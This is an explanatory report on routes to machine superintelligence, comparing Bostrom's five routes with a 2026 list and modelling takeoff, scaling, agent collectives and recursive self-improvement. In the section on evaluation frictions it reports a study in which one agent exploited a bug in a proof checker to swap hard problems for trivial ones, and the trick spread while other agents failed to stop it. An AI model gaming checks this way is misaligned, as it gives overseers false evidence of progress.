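# Routes to machine superintelligence, and which developments to hasten or delay

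## What superintelligence means and why the order of inventions matters

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that greatly exceeds human intelligence in nearly every field. Most researchers who expect it think it will be a machine, and that it will come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work a person can do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the transition from AGI to superintelligence could be short and could threaten human survival. The outcome may depend on what else people have invented by then, and above all on whether they have learned to control such a machine. So the people who build, fund and regulate AI have to decide which developments to hasten and which to delay. Bostrom named this policy differential technological development.

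### How far above people?

Writers disagree on how capable a superintelligence has to be. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, meant an intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. It could run on one computer, a network of them or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book defines superintelligence more loosely, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online group's notes on the book, as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition still compares a superintelligence with individual people.

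*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a much higher bar. It defines AGI as performing at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as outperforming large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. In the paper's example, tens of thousands of experts work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and a superintelligence has to do better in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, for example, it would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of work within one year. The example limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with better tools can do more, and in the extreme case a human group could match any superintelligence by first building one and then using it.

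The two definitions differ widely. A machine that clearly outdoes the best individual in every field meets Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, but it might still lose to 20,000 coordinated physicists. Two forecasters could therefore agree on everything about a future machine and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent, so a predicted date means little unless the forecaster specifies the definition. Copying further blurs the line between the two. As Genewein and colleagues point out, anyone with the hardware can duplicate a digital system exactly, including its memories, so a laboratory with one expert-level system soon has many. Whether the copies together meet the stricter definition depends on how well they divide the work.

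### Speed, collective and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence described in Bostrom's 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A person sped up tenfold, for example, would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It does best on jobs that split into parts, such as translating a thousand books with one translator for each. It gains little when searching for a single fact, because ten people are only slightly quicker at this than one. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The usual comparison is with other animals, since a chimpanzee with ten times as long to think would still not follow a proof in geometry.

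Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so their differences matter mainly at the start. They matter then because the collective form looks the easiest to reach, and people disagree about how much adding more minds would help. One participant in the reading group had counted significant advances per scientist on four lists and found a fall of three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, which suggests that more minds add very little. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The count was informal and its author had not put the data online, so it is weak evidence. It may also be a poor guide to machines. Human scientists have to share what they know through talk and papers, whereas Genewein and colleagues note that copies of one AI system could share memories and even the raw learning signal directly.

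### Takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people usually describe it by how long it takes. *Superintelligence 6* sets out Bostrom's scheme, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In a slow takeoff a government can pass laws and replace the ones that fail, while in a fast one it can only use what it prepared beforehand.

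Bostrom modelled the pace with one relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Nick Bostrom calls the effort put into improving an AI "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". The effort includes the work of human researchers, the money and hardware that support them, and whatever the AI contributes to its own improvement. He calls the point after which the AI supplies most of the effort the "crossover".

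The relation is true by definition, so we can't use it to predict anything until we specify how effort and resistance change. If a human-level machine has an ability of 1, and effort starts at 1 and resistance at 5, then ability at first rises by 0.2 a year. The numbers are illustrative, and measuring ability on a single scale is a simplification.

| Effort | Resistance | Ability after one year | Years to reach 10 |
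|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | Stays at 5 | 1.20 | 45 |
| Equals the machine's ability | Stays at 5 | 1.22 | 11.5 |
| Equals the machine's ability | Falls (5 ÷ ability) | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| Equals the machine's ability | Rises (5 × ability) | 1.20 | 45 |

Growth is exponential in the second row and hyperbolic in the third, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. The hyperbolic formula yields infinite ability at year five. No physical system reaches infinite ability, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape well before that point. The last row shows that self-improvement need not produce an explosion, since rising resistance can cancel the machine's whole contribution. After one year the four cases lie within about 4% of each other, so an observer whose measurements were off by 5% could not tell a takeoff of four and a half years from one of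 forty-five.

Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, without excluding a slow one. He expected effort to rise, because a human-level machine would attract investment and then begin to help. He expected resistance to hold steady or drop, partly because a new machine could buy more hardware and read the whole internet. The reading group's notes object that developers would surely have used cheap hardware and free text to reach human level, leaving no reserve for afterwards. This objection has held up well, at least for text. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's systems, which they do not yet count as AGI, can already memorise large parts of the internet. The notes also question how much extra effort would speed up progress. Public funding for renewable energy in the rich countries rose steeply around 1980, but the technology's measured progress hardly changed. That was a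 quick look at one industry, but it is a reason not to assume that doubling the money doubles the pace. The case for a quick takeoff then rests mostly on how much work the AI itself can do.

### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, described the feedback loop in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He imagined a machine that could design a better machine, and then an "explosion" after which machines would handle all of science and technology. He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. In the first sentence of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".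 He also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge repeats in the essay *Technological Singularity*.

Good later reversed himself. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, James Barrat reports a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, then eighty-two, suspected that the word "survival" in his famous sentence should be "extinction". He now thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. Nothing in the passage suggests that he had changed his view of what the machines could do.

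*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that people can affect the rate at which technologies develop, and perhaps their sequence, even where bans are inadequate. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could wipe out humanity. Bostrom's main example of why sequence matters was superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, the construction of objects atom by atom. Even if both are eventually invented, the total risk depends on which comes first. Superintelligence can shorten the dangerous interval between nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them, whereas nanotechnology does little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom therefore wanted superintelligence early, with one possible exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human brains into computers, and someone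 who thought that was the safer way to superintelligence might want nanotechnology first.

The argument's weakness is its assumption that people will have to face the same dangers from superintelligence "at some point no matter what". If researchers can reduce those dangers by learning how to control such a machine, an early arrival is more dangerous because it leaves them less time to learn. The 2014 book gives this consideration much more room. In its first chapter, Bostrom hopes that people will have gained the mastery to survive an intelligence explosion by the time they can set one off. In *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that what counts is the speed of progress towards AGI relative to the speed of progress on controlling it. He concluded that slower progress towards AGI is better in most cases, but conceded that the question is far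 from simple.

One complication is an argument by Eric Drexler, which Bostrom's book retells and Häggström quotes in full. He claimed that society will prepare for a dangerous technology only when a large effort to build it is under way. An effort that begins early has poorer tools and so takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare. On this argument, the technology's danger is a reason to begin at once. Bostrom and Häggström were both uneasy about this style of reasoning, in which people advocate whatever will provoke the right reaction and nobody can tell any longer what others believe. The argument no longer applies to AI, because the large effort already exists, and it doesn't support making that effort larger.

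### Does everything feasible get built?

The timing and order of inventions become central questions only if superintelligence will arrive eventually. Bostrom thinks it will, based on what *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) named the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions can speed up or delay a capability but cannot prevent it. Instruments and general understanding keep improving, so eventually a neglected technology becomes easy enough to develop with very little effort, or somebody reaches the same capability another way. If the conjecture is right, people can still influence when a technology arrives, what arrives before it, and who builds it. They can also influence how it is used,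 since the conjecture is only about which capabilities people obtain.

Bostrom names two ways his conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too hard to develop even with endless effort, or people might simply never develop something they could have. History gives some reason to worry about the second. Craftsmen in the ancient Americas put wheels on small figurines, but their societies apparently never used wheels for serious transport. Paper lanterns seem to have flown on hot air before the year 200, yet nobody went up in a balloon until 1783. Airlines carried passengers faster than sound for a quarter of a century, then stopped in 2003.

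None of these cases strictly refutes the conjecture. The airlines gave up a use of the technology but not the capability, and the balloon was eventually invented. Only a feasible technology that never arrives would be a counterexample, and nobody can observe that. But a conjecture that allows any length of delay is of much less practical interest, because for a government making a decision in 2026, a delay of fifteen centuries has the same effect as a permanent ban.

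AI differs in most respects from the technologies that people neglected, because it can make a great deal of money. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. AI only partly fits that description, because the most capable models depend on advanced chips and enormous data centres, which a government can find and count. But this means of control weakens as computing costs fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A long delay is therefore conceivable, but whoever enforced it would have to monitor more actors, and smaller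 ones, every year.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Today's frontier models exceed people at many tasks but are still too uneven for Genewein and colleagues to call them AGI. AI systems have nonetheless proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and have found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted fixes. They also help build their successors. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Eryk Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code by May. Salvaggio doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion, because the gains are largest where a computer can check the answer. He also cites an experiment in which AI agents given open research questions failed to notice that an approach was hopeless and start again. Fairly few people make the decisions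 about AI development. Laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind choose what to train and release. Investors fund computing hardware, which has grown about two and a half times a year for a decade. Governments can restrict the work or fund it, and public and charitable funders choose which safety research gets done. These groups do not all see the same evidence. When the evaluator METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

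## Listing the routes from today's AI to superintelligence

Deciding which developments to hasten or delay requires a list of the ways superintelligence could come about. Bostrom's 2014 list, the best known, has five routes, and a 2026 list by Genewein and colleagues has four. The lists overlap less than one might expect because they have different starting points.

### Five routes in 2014, four in 2026

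Bostrom's first route is artificial intelligence. The second is whole brain emulation, in which neuroscientists scan a human brain in fine detail and run a copy on a computer. The third, biological enhancement, would make people cleverer, for instance through genetic selection. The fourth, brain-computer interfaces, would connect people to machines through implants. The last is to improve networks and organisations until the whole becomes superintelligent, and Bostrom counted the internet as a candidate. According to *SRG 4*, the reading group's notes on the second half of Bostrom's chapter, organisations become more capable through better communication, well-aligned incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways of pooling information.

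Bostrom rated some of the five routes more highly than others. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* shows only AI and emulation leading to full superintelligence. Enhanced people might reach a weak form of it, and brain-computer interfaces probably would not lead to it. Enhancement and better organisations matter largely because they would speed up work on AI and emulation. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom gave two examples of how one route could advance another. Smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner. And an effort to emulate brains would probably lead, before it succeeded, to AI that uses the brain's methods without copying any particular brain.

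Bostrom took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that one will succeed, but the strength of that reason depends on whether they can fail independently. Suppose each of the five routes has a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. If only AI and emulation can reach superintelligence, the chance drops to 51%, and if the same obstacle would block both, it falls to 30%. One participant in the reading group objected, "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." The feedback Bostrom described is evidence for this objection.

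The 2026 list divides the ground differently.

| Bostrom's route | Its place in the 2026 list |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Split into scaling, new paradigms and recursive self-improvement |
| Networks and organisations | Collectives of AI agents, with AI in place of people |
| Whole brain emulation | Absent, though a new paradigm could use brain-like chips |
| Biological enhancement | Absent |
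| Brain-computer interfaces | Absent |

Genewein and colleagues start from AI alone because they ask a narrower question. They assume that somebody has built AGI and ask how it could advance further, which excludes other ways of reaching human-level intelligence. Starting from AI also makes more sense now than in 2014, when Bostrom wrote that nobody knew which path would reach superintelligence first, because AI has since had a decade of rapid growth. But a route's absence from the 2026 list is not evidence against it. The list doesn't help a funder deciding about brain scanning or anyone who doubts that AGI is coming.

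### Scaling

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power and, lately, also letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers. It is the only one of the four routes with a record long enough to extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues recount that performance has often followed an approximate power law, in which each tenfold increase in resources removes about the same fraction of the remaining error. Model size and data have to grow together, as DeepMind learned when its model Chinchilla beat larger models that had been trained on too little text.

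The usual measure of the resources is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors:

hardware (1.5) × investment (2.5) × algorithms (3) = 11.25 times a year

They round this down to 10. The hardware factor is the yearly gain in computing power per dollar, which has held for six decades. The investment factor is the growth in spending on hardware over the last decade. Their product is 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in computing power behind the largest training runs. The algorithmic factor is less certain. It comes from image recognition, where the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. A newer estimate for modern models is sixfold, and outsiders can only estimate the efficiency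 of the leading laboratories' algorithms indirectly.

If investors stop raising their spending, the investment factor becomes 1 and effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year. It still grows because the same budget buys better chips each year, and better algorithms get more out of them.

| Case | Growth a year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve sixfold | 22.5 | 5.8 million | 33 trillion |
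| All three trends continue | 11.25 | 180,000 | 32 billion |
| Spending stays level | 4.5 | 1,845 | 3.4 million |
| Spending stays level and algorithms improve only twofold | 3 | 243 | 59,000 |

The twofold figure in the last row is illustrative, but a freeze on spending could also lower the algorithmic factor, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. The figure of 4.5 may therefore be too optimistic.

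Even the rounded tenfold rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion in a decade. Someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could then run more copies than there are people. The main uncertainty about scaling is how much the extra compute would improve ability. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the remaining error. Ten years at the tenfold rate would cut the error to 11% of today's level, compared with 23% if spending stayed level, so several thousand times more compute would only about halve the error.

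Nobody knows what a model with a tenth of today's errors could do. Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, although researchers later attributed at least some of these jumps to how the tests were scored. Giving today's models more computing when they answer helps, but their performance levels off fairly quickly. Similarly, more computing makes a chess engine stronger, but no computer could search every line of play, and the big gains came from better ways of choosing which lines to search.

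### New paradigms

That is the case for a second route, in which researchers change the method. At present, developers train a large neural network to predict human-made text and other data, adjust it in several further stages, and then freeze it, so it doesn't go on learning from its work. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this recipe won't reach even AGI without additions such as continual learning, a much larger working memory and reliable decision-making in changing surroundings. They call such additions evolutions of the current paradigm, and reserve "paradigm shift" for a sharper break, such as chips that imitate the spiking of neurons, or models that learn from the outset by trial and error.

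A new paradigm would get more ability from the same amount of compute. For example, a method that needed a thousandth of the computing power for the same result would match three years of compute growth at tenfold a year, and the gain could arrive all at once.

There is little evidence that such a leap is coming. The algorithmic gains of the last decade came mostly from many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But a developer who keeps adding parts may gradually end up with a different paradigm. Over the past year, for example, the training stages that follow the initial text prediction have started to use as much computing power as that first stage, or more.

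The main uncertainty is that nobody can forecast a discovery or how much computing power, energy and data it will require. A promising method's advantages may also appear only at large scale, so somebody has to pay for a large trial using chips and software designed for the old method. This slows the route and favours rich laboratories.

The choice of paradigm may also matter for safety. In The Conversation, Bostrom preferred a mathematical approach from first principles, because programmers would have to understand what they were building. He considered imitating the brain or relying on brute computing force less desirable, since either could succeed without that understanding. Today's approach is closer to brute force than to mathematics, so a shift away from it could make AI safer as well as more capable, but it could equally produce something that people understand even less.

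### Collectives of agents

The third route is that many copies of human-level AI systems together become what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence. This could happen even if individual systems stopped improving once they reached human level, because computing power would continue to grow and its owners could run millions of copies. A company might organise the agents centrally, or they might specialise and trade with one another in a market for AI services. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI organisations could do without much of the hierarchy that people need, because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. They think a large enough group of human-level systems would probably be superhuman, at least in the quantity of work it could do.

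The best-known large collective is the one that produced OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started. It also reports that work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments, of output. The work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

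A group of agents thus settled in four days a question that had been open for roughly 90 years, which supports the route. It is much harder to determine how much of the success came from the size of the group, because OpenAI reported no attempt at the same problem by one agent or by a hundred. The closest comparison is its work on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about those equations in about 50 hours, using at most 5,000 agent-hours, against as many as 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. But the problems differ, and the larger group started with the Euler solution, so the two results don't show how performance changes with the number of agents.

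The model was also new. OpenAI described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and replaced it during the run with a version that had trained for longer. Part of the apparent effect of numbers must therefore come from the better model.

People did much of the coordinating too. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, with some looking for a proof and others for a disproof. After the Euler result, they moved agents over from other problems. Later they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that went on to succeed. The agents produced only one message for every 48,000 tokens of output, which suggests that they mostly worked alone, unless the messages were very long.

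Mathematics suits this way of working, because a thousand failed attempts do no harm if a computer can identify the one that succeeds. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to put the proof into a computer-checkable form. Most of what a company or a government does has no such check. Large groups are also not the only way to get results in this field. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after one by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and that OpenAI recognised their priority on another version of the Euler problem.

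Controlled experiments have had more mixed results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, all with the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team under a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in a game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse, because splitting the budget left each agent with too little capacity to reason through the whole problem. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when there was a central checker.

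These results are less directly relevant to this route than they seem, because Kim and colleagues asked how best to divide a fixed budget, while the case for collectives depends on a budget that grows about tenfold a year. Someone with ten times the money can hire more agents without taking resources from the existing ones. But they could also spend it on a larger model, and no experiment has yet established when more agents are the better purchase.

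A larger budget does not remove another limit, which is the share of a task that has to happen in sequence. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts a standard formula from computer design:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − F) + F ÷ (N × E)]

Here F is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, N is the number of agents, and E is the efficiency left after the cost of coordinating them. With E at 0.8 and illustrative values for the rest, the formula gives these speed-ups:

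| Share of the work in parallel | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 45 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 74 | 889 | 1,000 |

Using a hundred times as many agents speeds up the work twelvefold in the last row and hardly at all in the first. Assuming that E stays constant is also generous. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that communication, synchronisation and duplicated work can all grow with the number of agents, although a well-chosen structure can keep them down. We cannot determine F for mathematical research from OpenAI's run, because a single result is not enough to fix several unknowns.

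The formula covers only speed. The main uncertainty about collectives is whether a group can think of things that none of its members could. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. Copies of one model work well in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether copies that differ only in their instructions would gain much from differences in knowledge.

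### Seven frictions

In the fourth route, recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which could speed up the other three routes. Genewein and colleagues name seven frictions that might slow or halt progress, and link many of these to particular routes. The other links below are this report's inferences from how the routes work.

| Friction | Routes it slows most | What might counter it |
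|---|---|---|
| Shortage of good data | Scaling; self-improvement through a model's own output | Simulation and learning by interaction |
| Cost of money, chips and energy | Scaling; collectives; experiments for self-improvement | Efficiency gains and income from AI |
| Limits of neural networks | Scaling | A new paradigm |
| Research getting harder | New paradigms; self-improvement | AI researchers |
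| Abstraction barrier | Scaling; self-improvement | Learning from raw observation |
| Difficulty of evaluation | Self-improvement; scaling; collectives | Automated tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | All four | Competition between companies and states |

The most discussed obstacle is the shortage of data. One estimate is that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, and models that train naively on their own output can get worse. But AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength without human games by searching for better moves than its first guesses and learning from what it found. Language models can do something similar wherever a program can tell a better answer from a worse one. The shortage should therefore hurt least in mathematics and coding, and most in fields where judging an answer requires a person or takes years.

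Cost matters most for scaling and collectives, because both need chips and electricity in proportion to their size. A new paradigm might need less of both. Money can't remove every physical limit. As models grow, for example, chips can spend more time moving data than computing with it.

A well-known figure supports the argument that research gets harder. Keeping up the historical improvement of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a laboratory with artificial researchers could have 18 times as many of them, at the same cost, after little more than a year of growth in effective compute. They concede that this growth includes new investment, which means the cost would not stay the same. Without new investment, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, so an 18-fold increase takes about 1.9 years, still far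 less than the half-century it took for chip research. However, the reply covers only the thinking involved in research. Experiments would still take time, because adding artificial researchers does not speed up physical processes such as chemical reactions.

Two of the frictions concern what neural networks can learn. The broader worry is that they have flaws that nothing added to them will fix, such as a tendency to state falsehoods confidently. These flaws have lessened with each generation of frontier models, which counts against the worry without refuting it. The abstraction barrier is a more specific hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, that a system trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw data. Lerchner and his co-authors think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models,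 all of it from before Newton, would arrive at general relativity. Nobody can run this test, because not enough text from that period exists. The recent proofs don't settle the matter either, since Lerchner and his co-authors treat theorem-proving as exploration within concepts that people supplied. They suggest that collectives might get past the barrier through numbers. Adding agents would make a collective faster and more productive, but it is hard to see why it would let the group form a new concept if none of its members can.

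Evaluation is the friction that bears most directly on recursive self-improvement, because a system that improves itself needs a signal of which changes are improvements. That signal becomes scarce once AI surpasses the people who would judge it, and agents can corrupt it. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, and the scores alone would have suggested rapid progress in mathematics. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others.

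Unlike the other six, deliberate slowdown is a choice. It can affect every route, but new paradigms are the hardest for a government to slow, because changing an algorithm doesn't require a new data centre.

The seven frictions do not include the difficulty of coordinating, which is the friction most specific to collectives. Genewein and colleagues warn elsewhere that larger groups need more orchestration and bureaucracy, possibly with quickly diminishing returns.

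### How such a list misleads

The routes to superintelligence can be followed together, and progress on one can speed up another. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used a better model and a large collective at once, and an improved version of the model arrived halfway through. An algorithm that halves the cost of running a model lets a laboratory run twice as many agents for the same money, so one discovery advances both scaling and collectives. If a regulator treats the routes as alternatives and caps the size of training runs, laboratories may use the spare chips to run more agents.

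These lists can also miss combinations of their entries. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that the useful question is which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence at scale. Bostrom's list has organisations of people and the 2026 list has collectives of AI agents, but neither gives a separate entry to an organisation made of both. Such an organisation solved Navier–Stokes, and every leading AI laboratory is now one. Someone who watches only for autonomous collectives could miss a mixed organisation that becomes superintelligent first.

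The most serious planning mistake is probably to treat something that slows growth as if it would end it. If all three trends continue, effective compute grows a thousandfold in 2.9 years. If investors stop raising their spending, it takes 4.6 years. That would be a major change for the industry, but for someone preparing for superintelligence it is a delay of 1.7 years, if compute is what matters.

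Genewein and colleagues argue that AI would stall at exactly human level only if several frictions were hard blocks. With low confidence, they think progress is more likely either to level off before AGI or to continue fairly smoothly to at least a weak superintelligence. But these frictions, like Bostrom's routes, are not independent. A lasting chip shortage would simultaneously hold back scaling, collectives and the experiments that self-improvement requires. A long stall is therefore more likely than if the routes were independent.

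## Estimating how much AI speeds up its own development

Recursive self-improvement can speed up the other three routes, so anyone deciding what to hasten or delay needs an estimate of how strong the feedback is. A short growth model shows when AI research done by AI would keep accelerating. Measurements from inside Anthropic and OpenAI give some idea of how far the process has gone.

### The growth model

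Economists usually write Bostrom's relation, improvement equals effort divided by resistance, like this:

S′/S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much the same chips can do with it, and S′/S is its growth rate. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better.

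As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does it, R grows with S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Replacing R with S gives:

S′/S = c × S^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. When software doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.62, and the greater difficulty multiplies it by 0.71. Growth is then 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If λ is instead 0.5 and β is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. All these values are illustrative.

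| Case | Second doubling ends after | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 | 11.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| λ = β | 12 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.7 | 12.9 months | 21 months | 10.1 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In the first case infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.9 years, so the formula must fail before then. In the last case progress slows but never stops, and the calculation leaves out new chips, which would add to research effort from outside. As in the earlier takeoff example, the cases start almost alike, with less than two months between the extremes after two doublings.

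### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers call the ratio of λ to β the returns to research effort, or r. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. When a technology has improved at a steady rate, researchers can estimate r from its history without knowing either exponent. Steady growth means that rising effort has just offset rising difficulty, so r equals the number of times the technology doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled.

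Computer chips are the usual example of research getting harder. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings. If chip capability doubled every two years for half a century, it doubled 25 times, and dividing 25 by 4.2 gives an r of about 6. So even in this case, returns diminished slowly enough for an explosion if chips had been able to design their successors. But this estimate counts only researchers, and chip makers also spent far more on equipment.

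The result for AI also depends on what counts as research effort. Suppose algorithms have improved threefold a year. If research effort grew 1.5-fold a year, r is 2.7, and if it grew fourfold, r is 0.8. These growth rates for effort are illustrative, but counting only staff will give a lower rate than also counting the computing power used in experiments.

Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which amounts to an r above 1. They based this on how quickly research effort has improved algorithms so far. A September 2026 review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, agrees but cautions that the data are limited and the models stylised. It also estimates that today's productivity gains are below the level needed to set off an explosion, though newer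 systems are probably approaching it.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that diminishing returns make such an explosion unlikely. But β already represents diminishing returns, so whether they make an explosion unlikely depends on how large β is relative to λ. Thorstad's objection still has some force, because β may rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that researchers can find each idea only once, and that they have already used some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from the training data. An r estimated from the years when easy ideas were available may therefore be too high for later years.

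Even a reliable estimate of r would not be enough to predict the size of an explosion. The forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden) also depends on the initial speed-up from automating research and on how much software can improve before reaching its limits. If software could improve at most a thousandfold, the accelerating case in the table would end after 2.9 years, however fast growth had become.

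### Whether chips would hold it back

The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If the number of artificial researchers grows a hundredfold while the chips for experiments stay the same, the result depends on how well one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Here is what a hundred times the labour would do if labour and computing start out equally important (the values are illustrative):

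| Elasticity of substitution | Research output | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 30 times | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing are strong substitutes, so self-improvement could accelerate without more chips. This may not hold if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, because those experiments require more computing with each generation. Nobody knows which assumption describes AI research better. The firms also bought more of both inputs over the decade, and none tried using a hundred times the labour with a fixed stock of chips.

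Eth and Davidson consider two such obstacles, experiments that need a lot of computing power and the months it takes to train a new model, and find possible ways around both. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the obstacles may shrink as software improves. But laboratories have usually used all of these savings to make their training runs larger, and the obstacles won't shrink if they do the same with experiments.

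If computing turned out to be the limit, self-improvement would have to work through hardware. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a software loop from one in which AI designs better chips and another in which it helps produce more of them. The two hardware loops would probably be slower, because they require building factories.

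### Work that AI does not speed up

The work that people still do similarly limits the speedup. If AI does 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 20% + 8% = 28% of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would be only five times faster. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that also underlies the earlier formula for collectives of agents.

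Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company once AI was writing so much of the code. Anthropic then introduced an automated reviewer, which by the company's own analysis would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This illustrates the usual reply to Amdahl's law, which is that the share of work only people can do isn't fixed, and AI can take over part of each new bottleneck.

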